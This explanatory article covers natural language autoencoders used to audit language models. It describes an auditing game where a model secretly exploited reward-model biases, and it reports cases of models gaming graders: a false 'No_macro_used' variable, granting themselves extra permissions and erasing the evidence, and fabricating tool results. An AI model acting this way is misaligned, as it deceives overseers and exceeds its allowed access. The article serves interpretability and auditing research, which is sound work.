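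The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To win, it had to find the common cause of the model's odd habits, not just list them. The cause is that the model knows about the flaws and exploits them. In an earlier study by Bricken and colleagues, agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder when its training data included the documents about the invented study, and failed when it didn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained both their NLA and their sparse autoencoder only on generic text.

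Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with the NLA and less than 3% of the time without it. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the activations across the reply, and found readings that described this as a known bias of reward models. The sparse autoencoder had features for individual habits, including chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

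The NLA started as a copy of the model under audit, so it also contained information about the Oxford study. Some of these readings could have come from that information rather than the activation. This would matter less than usual in this audit, because the model also contained any information the copy started with. The activation evidently contributed, since the flaws never appeared in readings from NLAs trained on a later layer.

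The scoring helped the NLA a little. The researchers found that Bricken and colleagues' grading instructions gave too little credit to evidence from a model's internals, so they added a clause to correct this. The change seems fair, because such a reading reveals the cause, but it makes the results hard to compare with earlier ones. Agents didn't find significantly more habits with the NLA than without it.

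Searching the training data sometimes worked just as well. When agents could search only the data from the first stage of training, which contained the false documents, many searched for something like "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost at once. The NLA gave them no benefit, and the researchers describe it as almost a distraction. Agents with access to all the training data did worse, because they assumed the fault lay in the later stages and mostly searched there. The NLA helped these agents.

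So readings helped most when an auditor lacked the data or was looking in the wrong part of it, but even then most audits with an NLA failed.

### Motives, made-up results and misleading hints

Anthropic has continued to use NLAs in audits before release. In the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, a model had instructions not to use macros in a script. It used one anyway and defined a variable called `No_macro_used=True`. The readings described the variable as a way to mislead a grader. The script is enough to show that the variable is false, but not to confirm that motive.

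Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, describe two more examples from Anthropic's reports on its models. An early version of Mythos Preview found a way to give itself extra permissions on a computer and then removed the evidence, which the readings described as an attempt to avoid detection. In some readings taken during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its output mentioned.

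Since nobody knows the right answer in such cases, Bazzani and Mossing built tests that resemble them, using Qwen3-8B. (Mossing works at Anthropic and is also one of the researchers behind the original NLAs, so this isn't a fully independent check.)

In one test, the model had to infer a blogger's age group, a book's period or an essay writer's native language, either from the text or from an NLA's readings of a few activations taken while it processed the text. It was more accurate with the readings for almost all 32 wordings of the question, so the activations apparently contained information that the model couldn't or wouldn't give when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone. Showing the text to a stronger model would therefore have been simpler, though this isn't possible when the audited model is the strongest available.

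In a second test, the researchers gave Qwen3-8B office tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken. They kept the runs in which it made up a result and didn't admit it. Some readings at the made-up result contained phrases like "mock license records", and only about 1% of readings from honest transcripts gave a false alarm. The scores varied so much between training runs that the researchers didn't use them to compare NLAs. In these tasks, an auditor could also catch the made-up result by checking the model's answer against what the tool had returned.

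The third test was whether a reading could help explain a model's mistake. Qwen3-8B saw 30 multiple-choice examples in which a black square marked the right option, then answered a question in which the square marked a wrong one. When it answered wrongly, the researchers removed the square and asked again to determine whether the square had caused the mistake or the model would have got the question wrong anyway. A judging model then had to use a reading at the square to tell the two cases apart. The judge's score stopped improving after the first fifth of the NLA's training, and none of the researchers' changes to the method raised it substantially.

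Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done under other conditions. They cite a later study by Karvonen and colleagues, also from 2026, which tested whether several ways of reading activations, including NLAs, help predict whether an edit to a prompt will change a model's behaviour. None improved on predictions made from the transcript alone. To answer this kind of question, an auditor can make the edit and run the model again, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did when they changed the vodka to champagne.
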